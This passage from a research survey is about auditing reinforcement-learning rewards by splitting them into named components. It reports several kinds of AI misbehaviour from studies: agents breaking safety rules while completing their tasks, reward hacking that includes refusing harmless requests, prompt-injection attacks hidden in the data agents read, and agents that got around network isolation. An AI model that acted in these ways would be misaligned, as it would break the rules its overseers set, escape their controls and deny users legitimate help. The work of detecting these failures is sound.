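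The agents did worse when permission to use an outside vendor also changed during the task. Safe completion was 45.3% after training on task reward and 56.3% after training with the penalty, compared with 42.2% for the untrained model. All three again did all the work, so even the best policy got a perfect work score while breaking a safety requirement in more than 40% of its runs.

The certified count alone would also have missed most violations. In the simpler release process, the policy trained on task reward broke a rule in 30 of 64 runs, but only six of those runs earned more than the compliant bound. The other 24 broke a rule without gaining a certified advantage, so an incentive to cheat doesn't fully explain those violations.

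These exact checks still cover only rules that someone has encoded. Shen points to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents exploited weaknesses in their infrastructure to get around network isolation and reach other organisations' systems. In such a case, the intended boundary can be clear even if nobody foresaw the sequence of actions that crosses it.

### Keeping a safety score out of training

One way to look for unforeseen failures is to score safety in two ways and train on only one of the scores. Yu (2026) did this in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* with agents that use banking, travel and office tools. The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. A program called a gate checks whether each tool call follows a written policy, and the benchmark's security flag separately records whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

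Yu's main method trains Qwen3-8B to prefer its own successful, compliant runs to runs that the gate faulted. It never uses the security flag. A comparison method keeps the same good examples but takes its bad examples from runs in which the flag recorded a successful attack. The results on new tasks, with the gate switched off, were:

| | Untrained | Bad examples from the gate | Bad examples from the security flag |
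|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the policy | 37.2% | 10.3% | 22.0% |
| Successful attacks | 12.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 35.5% | 39.9% | 40.2% |

For the method that learned from the gate, the fall in policy violations is weaker evidence of safety because the gate was also the training grader. The fall in successful attacks is more convincing because training never used the security flag. The comparison method almost eliminated the attacks it had trained on, but 22% of its runs still broke the written policy. A developer who checked only the security flag would have considered the two agents equally safe.

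The flag stops being an independent check if a developer uses it to choose between versions of the agent.

The gate also makes mistakes. It faulted 71 runs in which the agent had completed its task, 26 of them for an action the user had requested. Training on those verdicts can teach an agent to avoid legitimate actions. Across all the tools, the completion rate for tasks that required the agent to change something stayed at about 21%, but for travel tasks of this kind it fell from 64.3% to zero in the one training run for which Yu gives separate figures.

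## Can a reward be taken apart when its components are unknown?

An auditor may lack component scores because the reward is a program whose terms nobody logged, or a learned model that outputs a single score. The developer may also keep the reward private, which leaves the auditor with only the policy's behaviour. An auditor who has the program can read the terms in its code. Otherwise the auditor has to infer them, and different sets of components may fit the evidence equally well.

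### Rewriting the reward's code

A programmer can change a reward function to return its terms separately, then apply it to stored states and actions without running the policy again. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, give this job to a language model. Their system answers questions about a trained controller. They tested it on a simulated plant in which two pumps have to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. The reward at each step is

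r = −(100e₁² + 100e₂² + ‖Δu‖²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the tanks' errors in water level and Δu is the change in the pump voltages since the last step, all rescaled.

The language model, GPT-4.1, receives the reward's code and a description of the plant. It has to write a new function that returns one number per component, and give each component a short name. The system then runs the function. If it crashes, another language model reads the error message and suggests a correction, and GPT-4.1 tries again. Kim and colleagues also describe an evaluator that checks whether generated code does what the user asked, but its instructions cover only the system's other coding task, writing alternative control policies for comparison.

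They don't report how often the rewriting succeeds or test whether the new terms add up to the original reward. Their 97.5% accuracy is for choosing the right explanation tool for a user's question. The closest available figure to a success rate for the rewriting comes from *RLAR* (2026), in which a language model wrote 118 new reward functions and 112 (94.9%) ran. A function passed if it returned a number for one minimal example, so one that gave every answer 0 would have passed.

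A much stricter test, as with logged components, is to compare the sum of the terms with the original reward. If the errors are 0.2 and 0.1 and the voltage change is 0.3, the terms are −4, −1 and −0.09, and the reward is −5.09. A rewrite that leaves out the factor of 100 for the second tank would run without an error, but its terms would add up to −4.10. The comparison should include states that trigger every branch of the code, such as an overflow penalty that never applied in the logged runs.

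This test does not detect swapped labels for the two tanks, because the terms still add up to −5.09. The auditor can detect a swap by changing the error in one tank and checking which term changes.

### Reward models with named scores

For qualities that are hard to check with a program, such as helpfulness, developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual method assumes that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B is

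P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the model's scores. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. It needs only one score per response, and the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that most reward models are treated as black boxes.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that scores 19 named attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained these outputs to predict ratings from eight datasets. A second network, the gate, reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The total score of response y to prompt x is

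R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) rᵢ′(x, y)

where gᵢ is the weight and rᵢ′ an adjusted attribute score. A prompt likely to produce unsafe answers should give safety a large weight, while a mathematics prompt should give it a small one.

The adjustment is there because most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity. Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbose

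They choose λᵢ so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the single-score model it was built from scored 83.6. On the safety portion, ArmoRM scored 92.2 and the single-score model 87.8. A much larger model from the HelpSteer2 project, which also has several outputs, scored 89.3 overall. But ArmoRM was trained on additional ratings and comparisons, so its gain over the single-score model may not come from scoring attributes separately. RewardBench tests only the final ranking, and a model can rank responses well even if some of its attribute scores are wrong.

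An auditor who uses ArmoRM's adjusted scores needs the unadjusted ones too. Suppose the adjustment subtracts λ times the verbosity score, and λ is 0.5 for safety. A response with a safety score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.6 gets an adjusted safety score of 0.5, while a response with scores of 0.7 and 0.2 gets 0.6. The response with the higher unadjusted safety score has the lower adjusted one because it is longer. The weights also change with the prompt, so the auditor has to multiply each score by its weight before averaging over prompts.

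Reward models with named attributes are still unusual. Of the five in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), only ArmoRM has them. A newer approach also learns the criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one component to write a rubric and another to judge responses by it. The resulting model, Rubric-ARM, scored 63.2 on a benchmark of writing preferences, compared with 60.3 for an earlier rubric-based model. An auditor can read its criteria, but a better match with people's preferences doesn't show that each criterion affected the verdict as its wording suggests.

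### Looking inside a single score

An auditor with access to a reward model's internals can split even a single score exactly into a contribution from each layer and a constant. This is possible because the model's last step is a weighted sum of internal numbers, and each layer of the network adds to those numbers.

Nadaf (2026) tested in *reward-lens* whether large contributions identify the parts of the network that matter most. He analysed ArmoRM and a single-score model called Skywork on about 695 pairs of responses each. He calculated each part's contribution, then replaced the part's activity on one response with its activity on the other and measured how much the score changed.

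The two measures hardly agreed. Their average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 means that both ranked the parts in the same order and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated. One likely reason is that later layers can compensate when an earlier one changes. Replacing activity can also put a network into a state it would never normally reach, so the second measure isn't perfect either. The parts are also layers of a network, which need not correspond to objectives such as safety.

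### Learning a split from experience

Other methods try to discover the components from an agent's experience of the total reward. They need a criterion for choosing a split, because some splits add up to the total reward but are useless. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) gives two examples. One divides the reward equally among all components, and the other puts the whole reward into one component and leaves the rest at zero.

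Their criterion is that an agent should be able to collect each component without collecting the others. For each component, they train a policy that pursues only that component, and measure how much of every component it collects. The method then maximises

J = Σᵢ Uᵢ(πᵢ) − Σᵢ≠ⱼ Uᵢ(πⱼ)

where Uᵢ(πⱼ) is the amount of component i that the policy for component j collects. The first sum rewards components that an agent can obtain, so it discourages components that are always zero. The second penalises overlap.

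Suppose an agent can reach a coin or a gem, each worth 10 points, but has time for only one:

| Split | First sum | Second sum | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in one component, gem in the other | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Half of every reward in each component | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Everything in one component | 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

The last row has a range because the policy for the empty component has no goal and may collect something by accident.

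Grimm and Singh tried the method on a small grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, a successful run put each corner's reward in a separate component. Other runs put all four in one component, or three in one and the fourth in another. They reduced this problem by giving more weight to components that were close to becoming trivial. They also learned four splits each time and kept the one with the highest J.

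In three Atari games, the components mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen. This fits the criterion, because rewards in different places are easy to collect separately. The criterion is less useful for safety. If a delivery robot collides with people mainly when it hurries to a door, a policy that pursues deliveries will also cause collisions, so the criterion gives no reason to separate deliveries from collisions.

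The method also can't recover a penalty that a bonus has cancelled. Each component receives a share of the total at each step, so if a robot earns 5 points and loses 5 in the same step, every component gets 0. In the Atari experiments, Grimm and Singh clipped all rewards to between 0 and 1, so the method had no penalties to learn from.

One method for splitting a reward has to restart the environment from chosen states, which is often impossible outside a simulator. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by splitting the return while the agent learns. Their network predicts a probability distribution for each part of the return and combines these into a distribution for the total. To avoid trivial splits, they add a training term that favours parts whose best actions lead to different predicted returns.

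In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots sharks and rescues divers, one part of the reward was larger near the surface, where the submarine delivers divers and refills its oxygen. The other part was larger when the submarine shot sharks. Under a policy that followed only the shark part, the submarine soon ran out of oxygen. The agents also learned better than Rainbow, a standard method, on the six games tested.

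Lin and colleagues chose the names "oxygen" and "sharks" by watching where each part was large. They acknowledge that the separate rewards are arbitrary, because the agent observes only the total. The split also applies only to the agent that learned it, so an auditor with someone else's finished policy would have to train a new network.

### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

If the reward is unavailable, the auditor can try inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain how an agent behaves. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply it to language models. They need sample responses from the finished model and from the same model before it was trained on the reward. They assume that training changed the probability of each response according to

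π_E(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original model, π_E the finished one, and β the strength of the pressure to stay close to the original. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that became more common must therefore have had a higher reward. With β = 1, a response that is now four times as likely has a reward 1.39 points (ln 4) above one whose probability hasn't changed.

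Calculating Z(x) would require every possible response. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a new network to pick out the finished model's response when it is shown with four from the original model. They use the network's scores as the reconstructed reward.

The method was tested by training models on five known reward models and comparing each reward model with its reconstruction. The rank correlation ranged from 0.81 for ArmoRM to 0.89. A GPT-4 judge preferred the responses of new models trained on the reconstructed rewards to those of the original models in 45.8–49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

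### From a reconstructed reward to a scorecard

The reconstructed reward is still a single score. To split it, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the reward network's internal activity with a few features chosen from a large set. The reward network's last step is a weighted sum, so each feature has its own contribution to the score:

R̂(x, y) = Σᵢ ωᵢ fᵢ(x, y) + c

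Here fᵢ is how active feature i is, ωᵢ is its fixed weight, and c is a constant. The scorecard lists the contributions.

To find features linked to reward hacking, the method uses 100–500 responses already known to be hacked. It flags a feature that raises the reward on those responses if its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. Suppose a feature for refusal phrases normally adds 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on hacked responses. That is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags the feature. A feature for relevant answers with the same standard deviation that normally adds 1.9 points and adds 2.0 on hacked responses would not be flagged, although its contribution is larger.

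GPT-4o then names each flagged feature by summarising the 100 pieces of text that activate it most. For a model that refused too often, the method flagged 19 features, including standard refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

Beigi and colleagues used the total contribution of the flagged features to detect hacked responses. The table gives the probability that a hacked response scores higher than a normal one (AUROC), so guessing would give 0.5:

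| Type of hacking | Flagged features | Original reward | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising an artificial reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Unnecessarily long answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The abstract also claims more than 90% precision in identifying hacking features, but none of the results tables gives this figure.

They then tried four ways to retrain the model: ignoring the flagged features, penalising them, limiting their total contribution, and fine-tuning on the model's own responses that relied on them least. Penalising them worked best on most measures. The table compares it with the original training and with InfoRM, an existing defence against reward hacking:

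| | Original training | InfoRM | Flagged features penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the true reward | 3.52 | 3.95 | 4.38 |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 89.8% | 90.5% | 91.2% |

The model became less likely to refuse harmless requests without becoming more willing to answer harmful ones, so the flagged features did affect the behaviour.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method only on three well-known types of reward hacking. The diagnosis needs labelled examples of each type, which they acknowledge limits its use against unexpected hacking. An auditor could read through the largest contributions without such examples, but the study doesn't show how well that works.

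The method also misses problems that training left unchanged. If the original and finished models both reveal passwords in 5% of responses, that behaviour doesn't help distinguish them, so the method has no basis for including it in the reconstructed reward.

### Two splits with opposite verdicts

Suppose an auditor knows only the total rewards of two delivery robots. Robot A passes close to people and robot B keeps its distance, but both average 6 points per run. Here are two possible splits:

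| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6 | 6 |
| Split 1: delivery | 10 | 6 |
| Split 1: safety | −4 | 0 |
| Split 2: delivery | 6 | 10 |
| Split 2: safety | 0 | −4 |

In split 1, robot A earns more for speed but loses 4 points for passing close to people. In split 2, robot B earns more for handling the parcel gently but loses 4 points for blocking a fire exit. Robot B is safer under split 1, and robot A is safer under split 2.

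If R₁ and R₂ add up to the total reward, so do R₁ + g and R₂ − g, for any function g of the state and action. Collecting more totals can't determine which split is right, because both will fit the new data too. A criterion such as Grimm and Singh's can select one split, but the reward's designers may have used a different split.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

An auditor who has only the agent's behaviour cannot be sure of even the total reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with anything an agent does. Doubling a reward or adding a correct potential-based shaping term leaves the best policy unchanged. If a robot has never met a person, its behaviour is consistent with either a huge penalty for hitting people or no penalty.

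Beigi and colleagues' assumption about how training changes probabilities rules out many of these alternatives. They prove that if it holds and β is known, the behaviour determines the reward except for a constant that can differ between prompts. The auditor can then compare the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, but can't tell whether the reward favours one prompt over another. The proof also assumes that the auditor knows the models' exact probabilities, but a real sample may contain no examples of a rare, dangerous response. The proof covers only the total reward, so another sparse autoencoder could still split it into different features.

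*GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to infer a reward from expert demonstrations and write it as a Python program. People can read and run the program, which makes it much easier to check than a neural network. The reward is still uncertain, though, because a different program could explain the same demonstrations but give different rewards in situations they don't cover.

### What would justify a label?

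The auditor can test a label such as "distance from people" by comparing pairs of situations that differ only in how close the robot is to a person. The component should get worse as the distance shrinks, and changing something else, such as the robot's speed, should not affect it. If the component changes with speed but not with distance, the label is wrong, however well it matched the examples used to name it.

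The component should also agree with a held-out measure in new conditions. If the auditor named it from runs in a warehouse, they can compare it with measured distances in a hospital corridor. Repeating the whole method with different random seeds also helps, because a component that appears in only one run out of five may be an accident of training, like some of Grimm and Singh's splits.

To claim that a component caused the policy's behaviour, the auditor also needs to change that component and observe the effect. Beigi and colleagues did this by penalising the flagged features, and harmless refusals fell. Nadaf's results show why a large contribution alone isn't enough to support a causal claim.

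The most direct test of a decomposition method is to hide the components of a known reward and see whether the method recovers them. Beigi and colleagues came close to this with ArmoRM, which has 19 named scores, but they compared the reconstruction only with ArmoRM's total score.
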